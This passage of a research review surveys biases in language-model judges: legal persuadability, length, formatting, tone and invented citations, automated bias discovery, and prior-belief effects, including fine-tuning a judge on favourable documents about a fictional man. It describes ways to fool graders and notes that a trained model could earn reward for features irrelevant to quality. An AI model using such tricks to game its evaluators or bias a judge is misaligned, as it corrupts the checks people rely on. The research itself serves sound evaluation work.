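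The overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average. For the most unequal pair, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. DeepSeek-chat had the highest of these scores and chose the stronger advocate about nine times in ten.

With about 100 trials per pair of advocates, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 rather than zero, because its verdicts would rarely split evenly. All 20 judges were more persuadable than chance alone would explain. The scores also depend on who is arguing. If the four advocates were equally good, every judge would score about the same as a coin toss.

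### Two reasons for a low score

A judge can get a low score by forming its own view of the law and holding to it, or by failing to tell strong arguments from weak ones and deciding more or less at random. Either way, the advocates end up near an even split. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that a judge is good, even though it means a party with a poor advocate is at less of a disadvantage.

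Suttle and Lillis used one-sided trials to distinguish judges with firm views from judges that cannot evaluate arguments. Each judge first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received an argument for the losing party, written by GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate. In one version the judge saw only the case and this argument, and in another it also saw its earlier answer. A judge with a firm view should rarely change its decision, but one that cannot evaluate arguments will tend to accept the argument it gets, because there is no opposing argument to cancel it out.

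| Judge | Persuadability with two advocates | Changed its decision: argument only | Changed its decision: earlier answer also shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.11 | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% | 77% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 86% | 92% |
| Mistral Small | 0.12 | 75% | 90% |
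| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.20 | 93% | 69% |

(The one-sided trials used Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available.)

With two advocates, the three large models and the three small ones scored almost the same. When given one argument and no reminder of their earlier answer, the large models changed their decisions in 7% to 17% of trials and the small ones in 75% to 86%. The large models therefore seem to have stable answers of their own, while the small ones seem unable to weigh two arguments against each other.

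The verdicts in the main experiment fit this reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases, whoever argued for it, while GPT-5-nano did so in only eight. GPT-5-nano also changed its verdict more often than any other judge when the experimenters reversed the order of the two sides.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its earlier answer far more often when it could see that answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. An argument that arrives after the model has answered looks like a user's objection, whereas a dispute between two advocates contains no single user's opinion to agree with. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often when it could see it, so a one-sided trial can give quite different results depending on how the experimenter presents the argument.

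None of this establishes how persuadable a judge *should* be. A judge who never changes their mind isn't considering the parties' arguments. Suttle and Lillis decline to name a correct level of persuadability, and had no scores from human judges for comparison.

### What won the legal arguments

A strong advocate may find points that a weak one misses, or may present the same points better. Only new points give the judge more reasons to consider. To see which difference mattered, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write half of their arguments from the facts alone and half after reading a summary of what the lawyers argued in the real case. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should narrow the gap between them and the strong ones.

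Persuadability was only slightly lower with the summary. It fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of them. In a more direct test, an advocate argued against itself, with the summary on only one side. The side with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge. It won 56% to 68% of trials when the advocate was GPT-4o, and 51% to 59% when it was GPT-5.1. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more, as one would expect if it had been missing points. However, only one of the eight results was significant by itself, and they aren't fully independent, because all four judges read arguments from the same two advocates.

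The difference between Irish and American cases is another hint that legal content matters. Judges were less persuadable on the Irish cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. Models probably know more American law, so they may be better at recognising a good argument about it. But there were only five cases per country, and the American ones may have given a skilled advocate more material.

Some judges also favored the side that made more points, while others favored the side that made fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the separate points in every argument, and Suttle and Lillis checked how often the side with more points won. That side won 55% to 59% of the time with the four Qwen judges, but only 43% and 45% with the two Gemini 3 Pro judges. Twelve of the 20 judges showed no clear preference. Because of the word limit, an advocate who made more points had less space for each, so this isn't a preference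 for length.

The point counts are unreliable. Two research assistants counted the points in the same 50 arguments and agreed on the count for one of them, mainly because one assistant often counted as a single point what the other split into several. The number of points also varies by advocate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.3 points per argument and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.5, the fewest of the four. So when Gemini appears to prefer arguments with fewer points, it could instead be favoring arguments written by Gemini.

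Suttle and Lillis also sorted the arguments into four kinds, which appeal to the wording of the law (text), the goal behind it (purpose), its fit with the rest of the legal system, or earlier decisions (precedent). Arguments that relied mainly on text did best. In a regression over all the judges, relying mainly on purpose instead of text had a weight of −0.44, which would lower a 50% chance of winning to 39%.

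Suttle and Lillis warn against reading this as advice to avoid arguing from purpose. An advocate may turn to a law's purpose because its wording favours the other side, in which case the weak position led to the argument rather than the reverse. But they also report that GPT-5.1, which won most often, relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its arguments, compared with 55% to 66% for the other advocates. All four advocates argued both sides of the same cases, so weaker positions can't explain why the other three used purpose more. GPT-5.1 may still have won for some other reason. The labels are also rough, since the model that assigned them matched the reference label for the main argument in only half of a sample of 50.

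The model judges' preferences partly matched those of two law graduates, who read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of the same case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. One graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro lowest, which won 33% of its comparisons, and the other ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest, which won 44%.

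The models may therefore respond to something in GPT-4o's arguments that lawyers don't care about. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs (kappa = 0.116), so their ratings are a weak standard for judging other ratings.

### Length

A longer answer often contains more substance, so a judge that prefers it may be right. A test for length bias therefore has to add words without adding substance. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired 50 short answers with expanded versions that introduced no new facts and were nearly three times as long on average. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. Soumik scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

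Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured length. GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured brevity (−0.12). Claude's score is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so the direction of its preference is less certain than that of the first three.

The same judges did prefer longer answers when the extra length added something. Soumik took 25 thorough answers and cut each to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of the pairs.

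Those experiments date from spring 2025, and newer judges seem to behave differently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested for nine biases in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They took pairs in which one answer was better, changed one feature of one answer and asked for a new verdict. They made each change to the better answer in some trials and to the worse one in others, because a judge that is biased against a feature looks accurate when the worse answer has it.

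The table gives the share of verdicts for the better answer. The figures for 2026 are medians of the five judges.

| Change | Judge | Before | Change to the worse answer | Change to the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| | GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| | 2026 judges | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| | GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
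| | 2026 judges | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| | GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 38% |
| | 2026 judges | 97% | 99% | 30% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five 2026 judges chose the better answer less often once it was padded. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell the most, from 94% to 75%. These choices may not have been mistakes, because the padding repeated what the answer had already said and the answers in each pair differed mainly in clarity. In one pair about the price of a pen, the worse answer is slangy and calls the reader "dude", but it is correct. A reader could reasonably prefer it to a clear answer that makes every point twice.

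The expanded answers in Soumik's experiment elaborated on the original, while those in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment mostly restated it, and restatement is easier to recognise as filler. Lukassen and colleagues also told their judges to ignore length, though the same instruction failed with the judge used by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues. The size and even the direction of length bias therefore vary across judges, so anyone who relies on a judge has to measure that judge's preference.

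Formatting affected most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* more than length did. Soumik gave them pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for formatted text was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. The preference was generally strongest for technical questions and weakest for creative writing.

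Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer also chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked the formatted one 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a reliable human rate, but the gap is large.

### Citations, broken reasoning and emotional tone

An appeal to authority relies on the reader's trust in a source rather than on reasons. Lukassen and colleagues had a model invent a book, a web address or a quotation and added it to one of the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with these invented citations. The 2026 judges were so biased against them that they usually chose the worse answer when the better one had a citation.

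The judges' accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the citation was on the worse answer, because they were reacting to the citation rather than to the quality of the answers. That reaction isn't necessarily a fault, since some of the citations were absurd. One credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about the last step in a bird's growth, and a judge is right to mark an answer down for a false source. Testing for bias would require genuine citations that support what the answer says.

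Distrust of sources might also explain why, in the legal experiment, GPT-5.1 with more reasoning and both configurations of Gemini 3 Pro marked down arguments that opened with a precedent, although judges as a group favoured them. The advocates couldn't look up the cases they cited, so strong judges may have had good reason to doubt them. This is only a guess, since Suttle and Lillis didn't check the precedents.

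The 2026 judges were mostly unaffected by claims about popular opinion. When the prompt included a claim that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer, they changed 1 to 6 verdicts in 100, after subtracting the changes that occur when a judge is given the same prompt twice. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 15 verdicts in 100.

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether judges assess the reasoning or only check the conclusion. They replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense but kept its correct conclusion. A good judge should then switch to the other answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked 35 of 100 such broken arguments, again allowing for chance. The 2026 judges overlooked between 2 and 10.

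This is an easy test. In one rewritten answer, for example, unicorn horns help determine the price of a magazine. A judge that detects such an absurdity may still accept a wrong answer with a sensible-sounding explanation, as some did in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording raised judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions by up to 8% on average.

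Emotional tone had the largest effect on most of the 2026 judges. When a rewrite made the better answer cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the judges' accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. They kept 56% of their verdicts when the tone was cheerful and 20% when it was angry. The same tones had almost no effect when added to the worse answer, since the judges had already rejected it.

These were answers to questions in mathematics and science, where anger serves no purpose. A judge that marks down an angry answer is therefore applying a recognised criterion, the appropriateness of the language. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and clarity was the main original difference between the two answers. Emotion can strengthen an argument, as some anger might in a plea against cruelty to animals, but this experiment included no such cases.

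Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. A typical one costs about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language-model judge. Like the language-model judges, the decision models penalized emotional tone and invented citations, and popular opinion swayed several of them. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts when told that most people preferred the worse answer, while two decision models built on it changed 26% and 27%.

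Some effects appear in the model's probabilities but not in its verdicts. On most of the tests, about 30% of verdicts changed when the model had initially given its choice a probability below 0.6, but only 3% changed when that probability was above 0.9. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer were the exceptions and overturned even confident verdicts. Elsewhere the probability often moved by more than 0.10 without changing the winner. Someone who only needs a winner can ignore such a shift, but it matters if the probability serves as a reward in training, because the model being trained can then earn a higher reward for a feature that never changes the winner.

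### Searching for biases automatically

These experiments all test features that researchers had already thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) automated the search for others in *BIASSCOPE*. Their program, BiasScope, starts with seven known biases. A large "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to trigger one of them, for instance by making it longer. The judge under test then chooses an answer and explains its choice. Whenever it chooses the wrong answer, the program prompts it to explain its mistaken reasoning further, and the teacher uses that explanation to identify the bias that seems to have caused the mistake.

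The teacher merges the duplicates, and each remaining candidate is tested on JudgeBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The teacher rewrites all the wrong answers to appeal to the candidate bias. If the judge makes more errors than it did on the originals, the bias is added to the list, and the cycle repeats with the longer list, up to four times.

Lai and colleagues ran the program on seven fairly small open-weight judges and confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source word for word. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. Larger models in the same family had fewer confirmed biases, from 48 in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters down to 19 in one with 14 billion.

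The counts are probably too high. Any rise in the error rate was enough to confirm a bias, so a rewrite with no real effect would pass about half the time by chance. The names of the biases also come from the judges' own explanations, which are unreliable, so the rise in errors is better evidence than the list of causes.

Part of that rise may be length bias again. On another collection of pairs, the rewrites raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it fell to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to their original length. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the key factor, because the error rates stay slightly above where they began. But on average, only about 2 of the 21 added percentage points remain. Cutting an answer short also removes its ending, possibly including the passage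 that misled the judge, so this test can't separate length from the other biases.

Lai and colleagues then used BiasScope to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, in which the rewritten answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals. Four of the five stronger models they tested did no better than guessing. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, while the best model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, did so 20.4% of the time. The test includes only pairs that had already fooled another model, Qwen3-32B, whichever answer came first. The high error rates therefore show that pairs that fool one judge often fool others, but they don't measure how often judges go wrong on ordinary answers.

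### What reduces the biases

Soumik compared nine ways of making judges more reliable, using 400 pairs of chatbot answers for which people had recorded their preferences. In the most successful method, the judge scores five criteria and reasons step by step before choosing. It judges each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table compares this method with a plain prompt and with step-by-step reasoning alone, and shows how each affected the judge's preference for longer answers.

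| Judge | Agreement with people: plain prompt | Step by step | Combined | Length preference: plain prompt | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
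| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama, though Llama's gain is no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Agreement hardly changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement of any configuration, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method.

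None of the methods reduced length bias in all five judges. The combined method made four of them favour longer answers more than they did with a plain prompt, including two that had not favoured length at first. The people whose preferences served as the standard may also have liked longer answers, in which case a judge could agree with them more by sharing their bias. Asking for more thorough reasoning may also make a judge value thoroughness. Step-by-step reasoning weakened the preference for formatting, from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

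Judging each pair in both orders can reduce accuracy. On 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially appealing, this step alone lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama. When the judge gave a right verdict in one order and a wrong one in the other, the method recorded a tie, which was always incorrect. Step-by-step reasoning without the second run raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on these pairs from 74% to 87%.

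Retraining the judge is another option. Lai and colleagues trained two models on pairs of answers in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to appeal to biases that BiasScope had found. Error rates on a general test of judging fell by only about one point, from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral-7B and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the same pairs without the rewrites raised the error rates to 20.6% and 23.2%.

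## Agreement with what the judge already believes

A judge shows prior-belief bias when it rates an argument higher because it already accepts the conclusion. Unlike length, formatting and tone, which an experimenter can add or remove, the judge's opinion of the conclusion isn't in the text. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) studied how human readers' existing opinions affect persuasion in online debates. Researchers usually define a model's "belief" as the answer it gives consistently when asked the same question repeatedly and in different words.

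### One added word

The simplest test keeps the form of an argument and reverses its conclusion. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ConvinceQA for this purpose, a collection of 27,756 arguments on 1,263 claims. Of the claims, 442 are misinformation, 348 are harmful and 473 are matters of opinion. Fifteen models rated the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7 and were told to judge only the rhetoric.

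Some of the arguments are a single sentence with no reasons, such as "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and its counterpart, "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19". Human raters gave both a 1, since neither gives a doubtful reader any reason to change their mind. A model gave the first a 1 and the second a 6. Its stated reason was that the second relied on evidence and scientific consensus, though the sentence mentions neither.

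Zahraei and colleagues subtracted the score of the original claim from the score of its negation. A judge that scored only rhetoric would have an average gap near zero. On harmful claims and misinformation, the gap was positive for every model and every prompt. With one prompt, the average gap on harmful claims ran from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. DeepSeek v3.2, a far larger model, had a gap of 2.51, so the bias isn't confined to small models. The largest average gap was 3.4 points, more than half the range of the scale. The five-point gap between the bleach sentences is larger than any of these averages.

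Agreement could also count for more than reasons. Models gave bare assertions that matched their training a 6 or 7, but gave well-written arguments for the opposite side a 1 or 2.

Judges give some empty answers low scores. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) used questions on which people have no consensus, and judges gave very low scores to one-word answers such as "Agree". The prompts asked about helpfulness and depth, so the comparison is loose. But the result fits the idea that a bare assertion scores well because the judge agrees with it, rather than because the judge can't tell that it is bare.

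### Instructions and explanations

Zahraei and colleagues tried four wordings of the prompt, including one that told the judge to assess the rhetoric regardless of agreement. None removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation. They report that explicit instructions to judge independently made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions, but an instruction with no effect would worsen the bias about half the time by chance. The instructions seem to have done very little in either direction.

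The team read eight models' explanations for giving bare assertions a score of 5 or more. In 1% of these failures, the model cited named studies or institutions that the assertion didn't mention. In 11%, it appealed to an unspecified scientific consensus. In the other 88%, it wrote that the argument lacked evidence but still gave it a high score. For example, one model gave a 6 to the claim that you can't tell someone's sexual orientation from how they look or act, noting the missing evidence but calling the sentence a "generally accepted truth".

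Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the judges detect the missing evidence but don't lower the score for it. The judges' explanations do show that most of the high scores didn't come from overlooking the missing evidence. But the explanations are weaker evidence of what did produce the scores, because they often leave out the real cause of a verdict, as the experiment with invented dates showed.

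### Essays, debates and fact-checks

A judge reading a one-sentence claim has almost nothing to assess except the claim itself, so the bias might shrink when there is an argument to read. Zahraei and colleagues tested this with seven models and three other tasks, using 100 pieces of misinformation and 100 harmful stereotypes.

In the first task, models scored well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. In the second, they scored two debaters whose speeches had the same structure, one defending the true side and one the false side. In the third, they checked each claim against an authoritative document. The document supported the claim even when the claim contradicted the models' training. The table compares four models on all the tests. The first three columns of results are for harmful claims and the last is for misinformation.

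| Judge | One-sentence claims: gap | Essays: points lost for a harmful conclusion | Debates: lead of the true side | Fact-checks: rate of overriding the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |

The four models had similar gaps on one-sentence claims but very different gaps on essays and debates. Llama and OLMo were much less biased when judging a full argument, while Gemma and GPT-4o mini were not. Llama barely penalised the essays, but it overrode the document almost every time. A judge's bias on one task therefore doesn't predict its bias on another, so anyone who wants to use a judge for essays has to test it on essays.

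The fact-checking result is also the hardest to call a fault, because the documents supported false claims and a fact-checker that accepts whatever it reads isn't much use. Overriding the document is an error only if the judge's task is to report what the document supports.

Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions, which is again no more than chance would produce. But one increase was very large. OLMo's preference for the true side in debates about harmful claims rose from 0.36 points to 2.86, and its reasoning referred to factual accuracy rather than how the debaters had argued.

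### The bias at each stage of training

Developers train a chat model in stages, and Tulu-3 is a useful case because its developers released the model as it stood after each one. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO uses the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model, with the strength of an answer defined as

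*s* = β ln [π(answer) / π₀(answer)],

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability before this stage began, and β is a constant. Training raises the strength of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the first and less likely to write answers like the second. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance to mathematics problems, and rewards the correct ones.

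Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap on one-sentence claims after each stage. These are averages over the four prompts.

| Stage | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Direct preference optimization | 2.40 | 3.24 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 2.41 | 3.17 |

Most of the gap was already there after the first stage. DPO then widened it by about 0.5 points on harmful claims and 0.8 on misinformation. The last stage left it almost unchanged, which is unsurprising because rewards for correct mathematics don't target how a model rates claims about bleach.

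Zahraei and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data rather than the method, because it appears at all three stages. But the experiment can't separate the two, since each stage used both a different method and different data, and it covers only one family of models. Training on the same preference data with another method, or using DPO on other data, would be a better test. DPO may also have made the model give scores near the ends of the scale more often, which would widen the gap even if its beliefs affected its judgment no more than before.

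### Whether favouring true claims is a fault

A judge that gives lower scores to arguments whose premises it disagrees with isn't necessarily biased. Ocampo and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, count the acceptability of the premises as part of an argument's logical quality. The claim that bleach cures COVID-19 doesn't deserve acceptance, so a judge that marks down an argument for relying on it may be applying the standard correctly.

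This defence accounts for the 1 but not for the 6. An argument also needs premises sufficient for its conclusion, and a bare assertion has no premises separate from its conclusion, so being true can't make it a good argument. Being true doesn't make it persuasive either, because readers who already agree have nothing to change their minds about, and it gives the others no reason to change theirs. The prompt also told the judges to assess only rhetoric, which rules out acceptability as a criterion.

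Some of the judges' preferences are unrelated to truth. Zahraei and colleagues wrote a second collection, RevealQA, of 2,947 sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention. Gemma-2-9B gave a 7 to the statement that Black people should be allowed to own property, but a 1 to the equally acceptable statement that white people should. Its explanation for the 1 was that the statement perpetuated racism. GPT-4o mini refused to answer when asked whether atheists or Jews are more moral, but gave "Atheists are moral" a 5 and "Jews are moral" a 2.

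Such preferences may come from lopsided safety training. Zahraei and colleagues examined two public datasets used to teach models what to refuse. One contained 42 claims of white superiority and the other 157, but neither contained any claims of Black superiority. A model trained on them might learn to treat any favourable statement about white people as suspect, rather than to reject claims of racial superiority. This explanation is plausible, but the imbalance doesn't show that the data caused the scores.

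### An invented person

When a test uses real claims, the false ones may differ from the true ones in ways that a judge could fairly penalise, such as sounding more far-fetched. To rule this out, Zahraei and colleagues invented a man called Dr. Soriel Anvik and trained two copies of OLMo-3 7B to hold opposite opinions about him, one on 1,002 documents that praised him and the other on 836 that criticised him. Because Anvik is fictional, the ratings could not reflect facts about him, and the sentences rated before and after training were the same.

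After the favourable documents, the score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and the score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After the critical documents, the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7, and the score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1.

The effects in these examples are far larger than average. Favourable training raised the scores of bare positive claims by about 1.2 points and lowered those of strong negative arguments by about 1.1. Critical training raised the scores of bare negative claims by 1.3 points and lowered those of bare positive ones by 1.7. Before any training, OLMo gave "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" a 7 and "Soriel Anvik is smart" a 1, although neither sentence offers a reason, so its scores for bare assertions were already erratic or depended heavily on the prompt.

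Even so, the average scores moved in the direction of the training both times, which is good evidence that acquiring a belief changes how a model rates arguments. Neither the wording nor the truth of the sentences can explain the change.

The judge in this experiment can reasonably use its beliefs to score acceptability, because it has to start from what it believes. After a thousand flattering documents, the model has as much support for Anvik's honesty as for many other things it has learned, and a person who had read the same documents would also accept the sentence more readily. But that person should still notice that the sentence contains no argument, so the belief doesn't justify a higher score for rhetoric or for the argument as a whole.

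The harm depends on whether the judge's belief is right. If the judge is right about bleach, its bias lowers the scores of people who are wrong about it. If the judge is mistaken or its information is out of date, the bias lowers the scores of people who are right, and their evidence may not be enough to make up for it. A user who sees only the final score can't separate the quality of the argument from the judge's agreement with it.

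Zahraei and colleagues warn that a company could bias a judge by fine-tuning it on even a small number of favourable documents about the company. In their own training, the model went through the favourable documents 40 times and the critical ones 500 times, though the effect of the critical ones was already present after 100 passes. These results don't show whether a single pass over a company's press releases would bias a judge.

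### Tasks in which truth shouldn't count

In some tasks the truth of the conclusion is irrelevant by definition, so its acceptability can't justify favouring the argument. One such task is judging whether a syllogism is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. "All metals float; gold is a metal; so gold floats" is valid, though its conclusion is false. "All cats are animals; all tigers are animals; so all tigers are cats" is invalid, though many people would accept its conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did better when logic and common sense agreed. Psychologists have known about the same effect in people since the 1980s.

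Marking against an answer key is another such task. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judges to mark an answer correct if it matched a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, either a random one of the same type or a plausible mistake. The judges graded one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows four of the judges' accuracy on science questions.

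| Judge | Original reference | Random wrong reference | Original reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

(Each wrong reference has its own baseline because the two tests used different sets of questions.)

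With a random reference, GPT-4o did no better than guessing, mostly because judges rejected answers that matched the key. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

Several details suggest that the judge's own knowledge is the cause. Judges did worse when the substituted name was a famous person and when the question concerned a fact that never changes. They did better on facts that change quickly, probably because a model is less sure of them. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the reference, accuracy was about the same as with the original reference. They take this as further support, but it is less clear than the other evidence. The original reference contradicted the judge's belief in those cases, so a judge that relied on its beliefs should have done worse with it. It probably didn't because its beliefs were weak on these questions, which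 it had got wrong.

Prompts helped only a little here too. On the science questions with random references, a firmer instruction cut GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2, which means the judge was wrong about two times in three. With plausible references, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8. Lee and colleagues suggest that when the reference is absurd, reasoning gives the model more chance to recall what it knows. But the reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better than the ordinary one, so training a model to reason seems to have a different effect from prompting an ordinary model to reason.

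### Newer models

GPT-5's results suggest that stronger models can set their beliefs aside, but GPT-5.2, a later model, had trouble doing so in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). When it was told to answer questions using only a passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage contained an implausible claim that contradicted its beliefs than if the passage agreed with them. This was the largest such drop among the six models in the experiment.

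The difference may come from the task. Checking whether an answer matches a short reference is close to copying, and Sun and colleagues found that conflicts with a model's beliefs had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence. Answering from a passage requires inference, which draws on the model's own knowledge. Judging an argument is more like answering from a passage, so GPT-5's good record with answer keys may not carry over to essays and debates.

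When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and use only its own knowledge, a plausible passage on the other side still reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. The model seems to have had trouble separating the passage from its own knowledge, whichever one it was told to use.

Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o and human annotators judge the same 50 answers. GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator less often than the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90). In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer being marked also said yes, but it followed its source passage in recommending sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Many users would be glad of this, but GPT-4o failed to follow the marking instructions.

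Results from the second half of 2026 bear on the question less directly. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested rarely accepted nonsense reasoning for a correct conclusion. Agreement alone may therefore no longer earn a high score from a strong judge, though the test questions had known solutions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can use tools to check facts. In one case, two runs of a judge both confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows. The run that had also received a false note from a supposed expert scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. The belief came from the prompt rather than from training, but the case shows that evidence a judge has checked itself may not override what it already expects.

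None of these experiments tests a judge from late 2026 on ConvinceQA's matched claims. Zahraei and colleagues compared models from 2025 or earlier, most of them small.

### Debaters and their own beliefs

Debaters, like judges, have beliefs. Researchers who want to use debate to supervise AI assume that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Most experiments test this by assigning one debater a false answer, but a debater that believes the false answer isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore first measured what the debaters believed.

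o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash first answered 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. The debates used the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed consistent after rewording, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to rule for a defendant. The models then debated each other in three rounds of about 200 words per turn, and in the main format each argued both sides of every question. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winner by deciding which position was right.

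All four debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. In one of the formats, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when both defended their own beliefs, but Sonnet's overall rating was much lower because it was much less persuasive when it argued against its beliefs. The advantage of arguing for one's own belief also appeared in consultancy.

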